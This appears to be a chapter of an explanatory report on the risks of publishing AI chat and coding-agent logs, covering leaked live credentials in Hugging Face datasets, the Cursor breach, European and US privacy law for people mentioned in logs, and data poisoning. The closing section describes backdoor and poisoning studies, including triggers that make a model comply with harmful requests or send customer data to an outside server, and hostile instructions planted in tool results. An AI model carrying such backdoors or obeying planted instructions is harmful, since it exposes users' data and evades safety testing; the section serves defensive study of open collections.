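In the summer of 2026, Truffle Security reported finding 221,303 passwords, keys and tokens that still worked in 6,003 public datasets on the Hugging Face Hub. Most came from collections of public code and web pages, but at least two had spread from chatbot conversations, one through WildChat and the other through LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Truffle Security makes TruffleHog, the scanner that pi-share-hf and the SWE-chat team run on coding sessions. It also sells a version to businesses, so it benefits when companies worry about leaked keys. The counts are still fairly trustworthy, because a key either works or doesn't, and others can run the scanner on the same public data. The company's estimates of possible damage call for more caution.

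### How the scan worked

In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey describes how his team copied the dataset repositories, including every branch, and converted compressed tables, archives and other formats into text. This came to 186.9 million files and about 7.6 petabytes, or 7.6 million gigabytes. The company's largest earlier scan of this type covered about 400 terabytes of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found nearly 12,000 credentials, according to TechRadar's *Private API keys and passwords found in AI training dataset*.

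The scan finished without errors on about 670,000 of the Hub's roughly 815,000 dataset repositories. The rest may contain keys that the team missed. The team found live keys in fewer than 1% of the datasets, but these include some of the large collections that developers use to train open models.

TruffleHog first looks for text that matches one of more than 800 types of credential, then tries to log in with what it finds. For a key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, it sends AWS a request to identify the key's owner, which succeeds only if the key works. For a database, it tries to connect with the username and password it has found.

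A live credential is therefore one that the service accepted on the day of the test, but the test reveals little about what a thief could do with it. Of the 3,343 AWS keys that passed the identity check, only 907 could list the account's storage buckets, where AWS customers keep files. The test also misses some working credentials. If the database in the invented session accepts connections only from inside the company's network, TruffleHog could not have confirmed the password, and the scan would not have counted it.

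For some credentials, the team also looked up the size of the databases and storage behind them. Ayrey writes that the team read no database rows, listed no stored files, and downloaded or changed nothing. They did not run any AI models at the owners' expense. The team still had to log in with strangers' credentials to get these results.

His most alarming claim is that one credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information about roughly 3.7% of the world's population, which would be around 300 million people. The claim is difficult to assess because he does not explain how the team could estimate this without reading any records. He promised details in a later post, but Truffle Security's blog, *The Dig*, listed no such post on 5 December 2026.

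### What the credentials could open

The table shows some of the types that Ayrey reports. Together they make up less than a fifth of the total.

| Type of credential | Live | What it could give access to |
|---|---|---|
| AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini | 11,496 | Use of models at the owner's expense |
| Database logins | 8,594 | Stored data, often from tutorials and side projects |
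| Google service-account keys | 8,557 | 3,811 cloud projects |
| Slack tokens and Mailgun keys | 5,885 | Company chat workspaces and email sending |
| Hugging Face tokens | 787 | Models and datasets; 237 tokens could change them |
| GitHub personal access tokens | 349 | Source code; 223 tokens could change it |

Many of these credentials protect almost nothing. Some databases were named "test" or "myfirstdatabase", and the median MongoDB database held only 2.8 megabytes. But the largest held 617.7 gigabytes, and another login was for a database connected with a US defence contractor. The GitHub tokens may be more dangerous than their number suggests, because a thief who uses one to change a popular program can reach everyone who installs it.

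Ayrey also estimates that thieves could take at least $920,000 worth of AI use a year. He multiplies 768 keys (742 from OpenAI and 26 from Anthropic) by $100, the default monthly spending limit for a new paying account, and then by 12 months. The real figure could be lower than his estimate, because a limit is the most an account can spend and some accounts may have no money in them. It could also be much higher, because some business accounts have limits of $50,000 a month or more.

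The AWS figures are also uncertain. In August, Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* counted 8,482 live AWS keys in Hugging Face datasets, far more than the 3,343 in the original post. The two posts may count different things, but treating either number as exact would be unwise.

### How much came from chats

The Stack (a large collection of public source code) and its derivatives contained 51,571 of the live credentials, almost a quarter of the total. Ai2's Dolma family of training datasets contained 28,110. These two figures overlap because some of the same code is in both groups of datasets.

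Ayrey gives the two examples from chat logs but no total. His figures suggest that chats contributed few of the most widespread credentials. Of the 19,380 credentials that appeared in ten or more datasets, 99.3% had passed through one of the big collections of scraped code or web pages. That leaves about 136 that could have spread through chat logs alone. Some credentials in chat logs may have appeared in fewer than ten datasets, so this is not an estimate of how many leaked that way.

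Most of the 221,303 credentials came from programmers who left keys in public code, not from people who donated conversations. The scan is still useful for judging donated logs because it shows what happens to a key once it is in a public dataset.

### The Infura key and the AWS key

Infura is a service that connects programs to blockchains such as Ethereum. Someone pasted an Infura key into a ChatGPT conversation, and WildChat recorded it. WildChat's makers removed personal details before release, but not keys. Ayrey found the key in 10,162 file locations across 1,131 datasets.

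The AWS key belonged to a Brazilian lending company. Someone pasted Python code for controlling AWS into a chatbot without removing the key. LMSYS-Chat-1M included the conversation, and other people copied it about 18 times. The person who pasted the code had accepted terms that allowed the release, but the company had probably never heard of the dataset.

A message that contains working code looks like good training data, so developers who filter WildChat or merge it into new datasets have no reason to remove the message. Among the code collections, two nearly identical uploads of one dataset shared all 19,977 of their live keys. Removing duplicates within a dataset does not remove copies in other datasets.

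If WildChat's maintainers deleted the conversation containing the Infura key, the key would remain in the other 1,130 datasets and in every downloaded copy. A model trained on the conversation might also have memorised the key.

Once Infura revokes the key, its servers refuse it, so all 10,162 copies become useless at once. Ayrey confuses the matter by writing that revoking the key "at the source" does nothing about the other copies. The key's text remains in them, but as he says later in the same post, a revoked key is "just a harmless string".

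If programs still depend on the key, its owner has to rotate it by creating a new key, putting it into each program, and then revoking the old one. Revoking the old key first is safer if a thief may already be using it, but the programs stop working until they have the new one. Neither method recovers anything a thief has already taken.

### Why old keys keep working

Many owners don't know that their keys leaked. To find out, the lending company, for example, would have had to learn that someone had used a research chatbot, that the researchers had published the conversation, and that it contained the key. Ayrey considers it unrealistic to email the owners of 221,303 credentials one by one.

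Developers who notice a leak often choose the wrong remedy. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* followed more than 22,000 credentials through the public history of projects on GitLab and Bitbucket, two code-hosting sites. Most developers who tried to fix a leak overwrote the file, deleted the project or rewrote its history, which makes the credential harder to find in one place but leaves it working.

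Others may be afraid to revoke a key because they don't know which programs use it. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026) reports that 64% of the valid credentials GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells secret scanning, as does Truffle Security, which got a similar result for AWS keys. In August 2026, Truffle Security re-tested 10,616 keys that had leaked in datasets, code and other public places over the previous four years, and 88% still worked.

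The same tests suggest that another reason is how little a forgotten account costs its owner. Among accounts whose spending the researchers could see, the median bill for July was three cents. An owner who never gets a noticeable bill has little reason to look for old keys, at least until a thief starts using one.

An exposed key may keep working even after the provider warns its owner. AWS had detected the exposure of 929 of the keys and attached a policy that restricts their use, but it had not cancelled them, and they could still be used to log in. 112 of these keys had a version of the policy that AWS stopped using in 2023, so their owners had left them active for about three years or longer.

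A later scan of The Stack v3, a newer snapshot of public GitHub code, found even more credentials. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports that half of the live credentials had been public for more than 784 days. The researchers estimated exposure time from the last change to each file, so some credentials had probably leaked earlier.

### What Hugging Face already does

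Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* explains that the platform runs TruffleHog on every push (an upload of changes to a repository). If TruffleHog confirms that a credential is live, Hugging Face by default emails the person who uploaded it.

The alert email goes to the uploader, who usually doesn't own the key. A developer who merges WildChat into a new dataset cannot revoke the Infura customer's key. The developer can try to find the owner or delete the conversation from the new dataset, but deleting it would fix only one of more than a thousand copies. Ayrey adds that many uploaders do nothing about the alerts. The alert also comes after the upload, so it cannot replace redaction on the contributor's own computer.

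Hugging Face revokes only its own tokens. If an organisation on its Enterprise plan pushes one to a public repository or storage bucket, Hugging Face revokes it immediately. It cannot revoke an AWS key, which only AWS or the key's owner can cancel.

The 787 live Hugging Face tokens in the scan fell outside this protection. About 700 had been scraped into someone else's dataset, and in 63 cases the owners had put tokens in their own datasets. One of these owners, the head of product at an AI infrastructure company, had a token in a dataset the company had published to test models. Of the 787 tokens, 70 had administrator rights over an organisation and 237 had write access, which a stranger could use to tamper with the owner's models or datasets.

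Spaces, the apps that people host on Hugging Face, have a similar gap. Gu, Pu and colleagues (*Your Space is My Zone*, 2026) found that anyone could read the running logs of public apps, and that Hugging Face masked its own tokens there but not other companies' credentials. Across the platforms they studied, they flagged 936 apps that might have leaked secrets even though the developers had followed the official instructions for handling them. They checked a sample by hand and confirmed many of the leaks.

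Credential issuers can do more than Hugging Face can. GitHub (2026) lets anyone who finds an exposed GitHub token submit it for cancellation, even without an account. GitHub then revokes the token and records this in the owner's security log. Someone could get a token revoked as a prank, but they would need the actual token, which they could use to do more harm. GitHub also reports other leaked credentials to the companies that issued them, but Truffle Security notes that it does not require those companies to revoke anything.

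In autumn 2026, Truffle Security started a programme to persuade more issuers to cancel leaked credentials in bulk. It said it was tracking 1.4 million that still worked. Bulk revocation would have protected the Brazilian company even if no one there knew about LMSYS-Chat-1M, although any program using the key would have stopped without warning.

### Where coding agents leave credentials

Coding agents can leave keys in new places. Claude Code asks for permission before running an unfamiliar command, and the user can choose "allow always". Claude Code then saves the exact command, including any key in it, to a settings file in the project folder so that it doesn't have to ask again.

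*37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (2026) describes how one developer found 37 credentials in such a file, which was syncing between his machines. Credentials usually end up there when a command begins with the key, as in `SOME_API_KEY="..." node deploy.js`. The developer recommends setting the key in the terminal first, so that the command is only `node deploy.js`. This also keeps the key out of the commands in a published session.

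Developers sometimes publish the settings files by accident. Someone who publishes a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, can easily include the whole project folder. In *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys*, the security company Lakera reported that it monitored about 46,500 new and updated packages and found a Claude Code settings file in 428 of them. Thirty-three files across 30 packages contained credentials, including npm publishing tokens and tokens for GitHub and Hugging Face.

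That is about one in 13 of the published settings files, but only about one in 1,550 of the packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* calls the credentials "live", but Lakera does not report testing them. Withdrawing a package from normal installation does not remove the old copy from the registry, so the owner again has to revoke the key.

Developers also write keys into the instruction files that agents read at the start of a session. *The New .env*, by the security vendor Radware, searched about 100,000 such files on GitHub. The researchers used a language model to sort real keys from placeholders, then checked the model's positive findings by hand. About 100 credentials were real and valuable, and roughly 300 more were weaker, such as passwords for test systems. Of the keys the researchers could test safely, 60% still worked.

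People seem to have typed most of these keys themselves. The researchers traced each leaked line to the change that introduced it, and only 10% to 16% of the changes showed signs of AI authorship. The true share may be higher, since developers can remove such signs. A key in an instruction file enters the model's context in every session, so the agent can repeat it in a command or reply that the developer later publishes.

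### Agent sessions and the Cursor breach

None of these counts is specific to agent sessions. Ayrey wrote that his team had also scanned Hugging Face's storage buckets and found "a vast quantity of new keys", but by 5 December 2026 *The Dig* had listed neither a follow-up on the buckets nor a separate count for sessions.

The clearest evidence about sessions comes from a breach at Cursor, which kept users' coding sessions for model training. It had permission to use them because the users had not turned on its Privacy Mode. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November 2026, reports that an attacker obtained a key Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that helped it train and run models. The attacker used the key to copy sessions from a storage bucket the two companies shared.

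A few sessions contained credentials that Cursor had failed to redact. The attacker used them to get into some of the software services Cursor's staff relied on, where they found old source code, customer-support emails and more credentials. On 29 October, the attacker used a stolen credential to place malicious copies of the Claude Code extension where Cursor's users would download them. Up to 5,000 users may have received one before Cursor removed them about 11 hours later.

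These sessions were private, and the attacker needed a stolen key to reach them. Anyone can read sessions on the Hugging Face Hub without one. Cursor reports that fewer than 0.01% of its customers had credentials exposed in the sessions, so a low rate of missed secrets was still enough for a serious attack. Cursor knew whose sessions the attacker had copied, so it sent the affected teams a list of keys to replace and asked the issuing services to revoke them.

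## European data protection law and the other people in a log

Contributors can agree to publish their own words, but they also tell assistants about colleagues, patients, clients and former partners, whom nobody asked for permission. Most of these people don't know the log exists, and they have no remedy comparable to revoking a leaked key.

### When one person's consent exposes another

Researchers call this problem interdependent privacy, because one person's privacy depends on what other people disclose. Gergely Biczók and Pern Hui Chia introduced the term in *Interdependent Privacy* (2013), a study of Facebook apps. At the time, a user who installed an app could give it access to their friends' details, and the friends never saw the permission screen. In the best-known case, which came to light in 2018, Facebook estimated that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained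 data on up to 87 million people through a quiz app that about 270,000 had installed.

Biczók and Chia treated the harm to friends as an externality, meaning that it falls on someone other than the person who makes the decision. WildChat also created an externality. The reporter who pasted in a source's messages got free use of a chatbot, while the source bore the risk. A clearer consent screen would not have helped the source, who would never have seen it.

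The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a way to judge such disclosures in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She argues that people give information in a particular setting, such as a clinic or a shop, and that each setting has norms about where the information may go. She considers who the information is about, who shares it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

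In the invented session about the broken sign-up page, the customer gave a company an address to open an account. The customer would probably expect a developer to look at the address to repair the account. If the developer publishes the session, anyone can get the address, and nothing limits what they do with it.

The theory also explains why "it was already public" is an incomplete defence. If the product is open source, the colleague's email address is visible in the project's history so that people can ask about the code. A training set uses the address for another purpose, although the colleague may not mind. The theory is less helpful for new practices such as donating coding sessions, which have hardly any norms yet. Nissenbaum also accepts that a new practice can override old norms if it serves the setting's purposes better, so her theory does not rule out open datasets.

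### The private person as publisher

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives the colleague and the customer rights of their own. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including a work email address. Most of its duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use the data. The employer is the controller of its customer database, but a developer who publishes a session for personal reasons becomes the controller of that publication.

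Publishing a customer's record without authorisation is also a personal data breach. The employer has to report it to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put the customer at risk.

The GDPR exempts people who use data for purely personal or household activities, so someone who keeps private chats on their own disk has no duties under it. They almost certainly lose the exemption if they publish the chats. In the leading case, Bodil Lindqvist made web pages at home in 1998 about herself and 18 colleagues in a Swedish parish. She described their work and hobbies in mildly humorous terms, gave some of their phone numbers, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working part-time. She was fined about €450.

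The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003) that Lindqvist's pages were not a purely personal or domestic activity, because she had made the data accessible to "an indefinite number of people", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The case concerned an older directive, but the same reasoning applies to the GDPR's household exemption, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 6 November 2003, C-101/01, Lindqvist*.

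In Lindqvist (2003), the EU Court of Justice ruled that the exemption for personal or household activities did not cover a web page about the writer's colleagues, because anyone on the internet could read it. A public dataset on Hugging Face is just as widely accessible. The court also treated a mention of one colleague's foot injury as health data, which the law protects more strictly, so a developer's complaint to an assistant about a teammate's long sick leave would also be health data.

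The judges left it to national courts to balance data protection against freedom of expression. Someone who publishes one chat to show that a chatbot gave dangerous advice has a better claim to that freedom than someone who uploads a folder of sessions without reading them. An American hobbyist with no business in Europe may be outside the GDPR, because it mainly covers controllers established in the EU and controllers elsewhere who offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour.

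### Legal grounds for publishing and training

Every controller needs a legal ground for using personal data. Consent is one such ground, but a contributor who clicks "OK" can't give it for the other people in the log. Uploaders and trainers would therefore usually have to rely on legitimate interests, a ground that requires no consent.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, described a three-step test for applying this ground to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). First, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Second, the controller must need the data to pursue that interest and have no less intrusive alternative. Third, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the interest pursued.

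Training an open coding model would probably pass the first step, since the EDPB gives the development of a conversational agent as an example. Publishing the customer's real name and address fails the second step because it is unnecessary. A model can learn to repair a sign-up page just as well from a session with invented details.

The colleague's email address is no more useful for training, but a trainer who overlooked it would have a better defence at the third step if the project's history already displayed the address. At that step, the EDPB considers what people could reasonably expect, including whether their data was already public, whether they have a relationship with the controller, and whether they know their data is online. The customer has no relationship with the trainer and does not know about the upload.

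Controllers can strengthen their legal position with extra safeguards. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* highlights two of the EDPB's examples: an unconditional opt-out from the outset, and pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes. An opt-out is of little use to a customer who has never heard of the dataset.

A controller relying on legitimate interests also needs a specific exception to process sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sex life. Few exceptions apply to third parties mentioned in a chat. One exception covers data that people have clearly chosen to make public themselves. It could cover a contributor's own diagnosis, but not one the contributor reveals about a former partner.

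The EDPB also cites a 2023 ruling in a case involving Meta. Under that ruling, when someone collects a mixed set of data in bulk and cannot separate the sensitive items at that point, a single sensitive item not covered by an exception makes it unlawful to process the whole set. Read literally, this means one sentence about a friend's depression could make it unlawful to process a million chats. Collectors might avoid this by filtering chats as they arrive, although ordinary detectors are poor at recognising sensitive subjects.

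### Telling the third party

Controllers who get personal data from someone other than the person it concerns must also inform that person, normally within a month and no later than when they first disclose the data. The developer in the invented session could easily do this because the customer's record includes a phone number. Few developers would tell a customer that they were about to publish the customer's home address, though, and the obvious alternative is to delete the address.

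A team that releases a million chats cannot find everyone who appears in them. The GDPR makes an exception to the duty to inform people where doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, particularly in research. The controller must then protect people in other ways, for instance by publishing a notice.

Replacing names with codes does not remove the duty to inform people. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from the former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, and several people complained that it had not told them. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU accepted that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. But the SRB's duty to inform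 arose when it collected the comments, so it applied whether or not Deloitte could identify the people who wrote them.

The case fell under a regulation for EU institutions that is separate from the GDPR. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the two laws define the key terms identically, so the ruling also guides how the GDPR is interpreted.

The ruling helps a lab that receives a pseudonymised file under contract more than it helps someone who publishes one. People who know the author can read a public file and recognise the story, and language models can now search the web for people who match a description.

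### The host's duties

In August 2018, an unidentified person falsely advertised a woman on a Romanian online marketplace as offering sexual services. The advertisement included her photographs and phone number. The marketplace's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her request, but it had already appeared on other websites.

In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the operator of an online marketplace is itself a controller of the personal data in its users' advertisements. Before publication, the operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person the data describes. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also try to prevent other websites from copying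 advertisements that contain sensitive data. The EU rule that shields hosts from liability for their users' content does not release the operator from these duties.

Hugging Face, which has an office in Paris, also publishes what strangers upload, but lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. An analysis on LexBlog emphasizes the facts of the case, including a severe breach of privacy and an operator that ran a marketplace. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) was "struggling to think of" a platform for user content that would not qualify as a controller.

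Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, lists what counted against Russmedia: its terms allowed it to copy, modify and pass on users' content, it accepted anonymous advertisements, and it decided how they would reach readers. Woods finds it unclear how many of these features another platform must share to be treated the same way, though the judges seem to have treated them as alternatives.

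Hugging Face makes datasets publicly available, displays coding sessions in its own viewer, and has encouraged people to use them as training data. A court could well find that this makes it a controller. It would then have to check for sensitive data before publication, which would include a chat about a friend's depression but not the customer's address. Its existing scan looks for credentials, and runs only after the upload. The duty to prevent copying is even harder to apply to a website that exists so that people can download data.

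### Erasure after copying and training

Under the GDPR, people can demand that a controller erase data it has no right to keep. A controller that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the request. The uploader of the invented session could delete the customer's record and write to the makers of any known copies, but could not reach people who had downloaded the file anonymously. Woods notes that the judges in the Russmedia case accepted that deleting such data from the whole internet may be impossible.

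According to the EDPB, training a model on a record does not automatically make the data anonymous, because the model can absorb personal data into its weights. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or obtaining that data through questions, is insignificant. A record that appears once in a large training set may leave no recoverable trace. Models memorise repeated text more readily, so a record that others have copied into hundreds of datasets poses a greater risk.

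The EDPB distinguishes three situations in which a trainer has used personal data unlawfully.

| Situation | Does the GDPR cover running the model? | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer runs the model, and personal data remain in it | Yes | Regulators decide case by case |
| Someone else runs the model, and personal data remain in it | Yes | The operator should have checked how the trainer obtained the data |
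| The trainer made the model anonymous before anyone ran it | Only for new personal data, such as users' prompts | It should not affect later use |

The second situation matters most for open models, because people download them from strangers who may have trained them on other people's logs. A European company that builds a service on a model trained on Fable-5-traces would be wise to ask whose sessions the dataset contains.

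Regulators can order a developer to delete a dataset or even a model, according to *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*. The Vicuna Team could have deleted one person's conversations and repeated its training for about $300. A company that had included them in the original training of a large model would pay far more to retrain it, and a regulator would probably order that retraining only for a serious violation.

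### The reform under negotiation

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that includes changes to the GDPR. One new article would expressly let AI developers rely on legitimate interests. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, still opposed this in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Its draft of 21 May deleted the article, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The article was back, as Article 88bis, by the time the member states agreed on their position on 21 October.

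Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, sees the article mainly as confirming what many developers already do. Developers would not need consent, but they would still have to weigh their interests against other people's, and people could still object. The privacy group noyb, however, warns in *AI* that the law would automatically assume that a company's interest prevails, even over people who have never been its customers.

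The customer in the invented session is one of those people. The record would still fail the necessity test on Cornelißen's reading, while a trainer could probably keep it on noyb's. Cornelißen has the better textual argument because the article refers to the existing legal ground, which includes the weighing of interests. But noyb has reason to worry that courts would assume lawmakers added the article to change something.

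The Council would allow sensitive data in training data only if it was left there incidentally. Developers who found it would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The publisher of an open dataset can hardly keep the data away from third parties, because publication makes it available to everyone.

The Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Council also added an article on pseudonymised data that resembles the SRB ruling. Employers would have to report a breach only if it was likely to create a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. None of this was law in December 2026. The European Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027, and the institutions would then still have to negotiate a final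 text.

### Confidentiality in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, and protection depends largely on who disclosed the information. Federal health privacy rules bind a hospital and its contractors, but not a patient's sister who describes the illness to a chatbot. A therapist violates a professional duty by publishing a chat about a client, but a former partner who publishes the same facts usually has no such duty.

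State privacy laws fill only part of the gap. California's, the best known, lets residents have some of their data deleted, but it applies to for-profit businesses above a certain size, so it would not normally cover a volunteer or a non-profit laboratory such as Ai2. People can also sue over the publication of private facts, but only if the disclosure would be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and publishing a home address would seldom qualify. Federal law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so Russmedia would probably have won its case in the United States.

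The employer is better protected than the customer. Besides copyright and any confidentiality agreement, it can use trade secret law, which covers information that is valuable because competitors don't know it. Private source code and customer lists can both qualify. A session may also reveal secrets that aren't in any file, such as a failed approach or an unreleased product that the developer explained to the agent.

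The employer could sue the developer for disclosing a trade secret, but publication may permanently end the secret's legal protection. Someone who downloaded the session with no reason to suspect a problem may be free to use what they learned. The employer must also show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret, which is harder if it gave its staff coding agents without rules about the logs.

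European employers have similar claims, but a European customer also has rights that do not depend on the employer. In the United States, a customer may have little legal recourse if the employer approves the publication.

### What a strict consent rule would cost

Supporters of open data have good reasons to oppose requiring consent from every third party mentioned in a log. Most mentions are harmless. Many of the names in WildChat belong to fictional characters, and a politician is not harmed when a student asks about her voting record. European law makes allowances for research. Requiring consent would also end most open collections of conversations while companies kept theirs, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues complain that open research is already far behind.

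The companies do not ask third parties either. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI pays people to read users' chats and rate the replies. The contractors see no usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes suggests where the user lives. OpenAI filters out personal details but admits that the filter can miss some.

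This answer works as an argument against requiring everyone's consent, which the GDPR does not do. It is a weaker defence of publishing whatever a log contains. OpenAI can end a contractor's access, but nobody can recall a public dataset. A coding dataset would also be almost as useful without the customer's address. Even researchers have to apply safeguards, which normally include removing personal details they don't need.

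It is also uncertain who counts as a researcher. A university team with a defined project probably does, but a hobbyist who uploads sessions for anyone to use may not. The Commission proposed a legal definition of scientific research, but the Council's first draft seems to have dropped it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

Personal chats are harder to anonymise than coding sessions. If a woman asks an assistant how to leave a violent husband, the husband is the subject of the conversation, and removing everything about him would leave nothing useful. If only his name were changed, strangers couldn't identify him, but neighbours still could. He might also recognise himself and learn what she was planning, so publication could endanger her more than him. Collectors should probably leave such conversations out even if the contributor has agreed.

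A simple rule, such as Trace Commons' restriction to public projects, can do a lot to protect other people mentioned in coding sessions, but there is no similar rule for personal chats.

Gated access, where people must accept terms before downloading a dataset, is possible for both. WildChat was gated when Don-Yehiya and colleagues added it to their collection. Gating can give the maintainers a list of people to contact when someone asks for erasure, but it does not stop a downloader from accepting the terms and then ignoring them.

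Removal requests work best if third parties can make them too. In its terms, ShareLM asks contributors not to share conversations that contain names or other identifying details, and its contact form lets people report someone else's conversation for breaking the terms. Third parties need this option because only the contributor has the ID that proves a conversation is theirs.

The third party still has to find the conversation. BigCode, which created The Stack, has a page where programmers can enter their GitHub username to see whether the dataset contains their code. A similar search by name or email address would help people find conversation logs that mention them, but strangers could also use it to look them up unless it verified users' identities.

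## Poisoning experiments and what they imply for open collections

A coding session with no passwords or addresses in it can still be dangerous to train on, because someone may have written it to change how the trained model behaves. Researchers call this poisoning. When volunteers supply the training data, an attacker can contribute poisoned sessions without breaking into anything.

### Who could tamper with a collection

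Trainers can find DataClaw exports by their shared tag and merge them, but anyone can put that tag on their own dataset. In each exported session, the assistant's name is plain text, such as "claude-opus-4-6", which a contributor could change in a text editor. The checks required before upload all concern privacy. PyPI, the site that distributes the DataClaw program, displays a signed record of which code repository produced it, but the exported sessions have no such record.

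Trace Commons is harder to poison because a maintainer reviews each donation. But donors can stay anonymous and don't need a Hugging Face account, so the maintainer may have only the text to judge by.

An attacker could get poisoned sessions into SWE-chat by publishing an openly licensed project that contains Entire's logs. WildChat's users directly controlled only their own messages, but a user can ask a model to write almost anything. People who merge collections into derivative datasets can also add or alter sessions, and so can anyone who obtains a leaked Hugging Face token with write access.

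### What someone could plant

The invented session about the broken sign-up page can illustrate four kinds of tampering.

| What someone plants | In the invented session | What the trained model may do |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoor, a behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger | The agent deletes the table without asking if the request contains a certain phrase | Behave normally until someone uses the phrase |
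| Promotion | The agent repairs the page with the attacker's software package | Recommend the package to other people |
| A fabricated session | A small free model wrote the replies, but the file lists Claude as the author | Copy the weaker model's mistakes |
| Hostile instructions in a tool result | The database returns text telling the agent to send the customer's record to a website, and the agent obeys | Obey similar text elsewhere |

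An honest contributor could unknowingly publish hostile instructions, because an attacker only has to control a web page or tool that the agent reads. A contributor who fabricates logs is dishonest but may not intend harm. Tens of thousands of people downloaded the Fable 5 sessions, so someone who wanted attention had a reason to pass off another model's work as Fable 5's.

### A fixed number or a share of the data

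A large collection is safer than a small one only if an attacker needs to poison a certain share of it. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative. Later researchers often reported the share of poisoned examples instead of the number, which made it seem that adding clean data would weaken the attack.

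Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

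Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which is the more likely use of conversation logs. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the switch to occur in over 80% of tests, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The model still refused requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed the backdoor.

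For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they fitted this equation to the results:

S = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

S is the success rate, n is the number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. With no poisoned examples, the exponent is 1 and S is close to zero. Each poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which moves S closer to 1. By this equation, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to get the same success rate with 100,000 examples as with 1,000. Other equations could fit the results about as well, so the trend is more reliable than the exact numbers.

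Some attacks do depend on the share of training examples that are poisoned. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, planted a hidden preference in a model and found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000.

In a collection of 18,000 sessions, about the size of SWE-chat, it hardly matters whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned sessions or a fixed share. A fixed count of 250 is 1.4% of the collection, and a 2% share is 360 sessions. If the collection grew to 180,000 sessions, the fixed count would still be 250, but the 2% share would rise to 3,600. Neither figure is a known threshold for coding sessions. The 250 comes from experiments in which poisoned documents taught models to write gibberish.

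One person could produce either number. In June 2026, Julien Chaumond, a co-founder of Hugging Face, generated more than 2,000 synthetic sessions by having two models talk to each other. That is eight times the fixed count and over five times the 2% share. If someone added 2,000 such sessions to the 18,000, the new sessions would make up a tenth of the collection. Nothing suggests that Chaumond wanted to deceive anyone, but an attacker could use the same method instead of writing sessions by hand.

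### Poisoned agent sessions

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) report the experiments most relevant to coding sessions in *Malice in Agentland*. They collected about 4,000 successful sessions in which an agent served customers of a simulated shop. They then added sessions in which the agent came across a trigger, sent the customer's details to an outside server, and finished the job as usual. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture and tested it on 115 other tasks.

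Training on 40 poisoned sessions had no effect. With 80, the model leaked data in 1% of tasks, and with 100 it leaked data in 97%. A developer could therefore test a model, find almost nothing wrong, add a few more sessions from the same source and end up with a dangerous model. The poisoned models also completed about as many tasks as models trained on clean data, so ordinary test scores did not reveal the problem.

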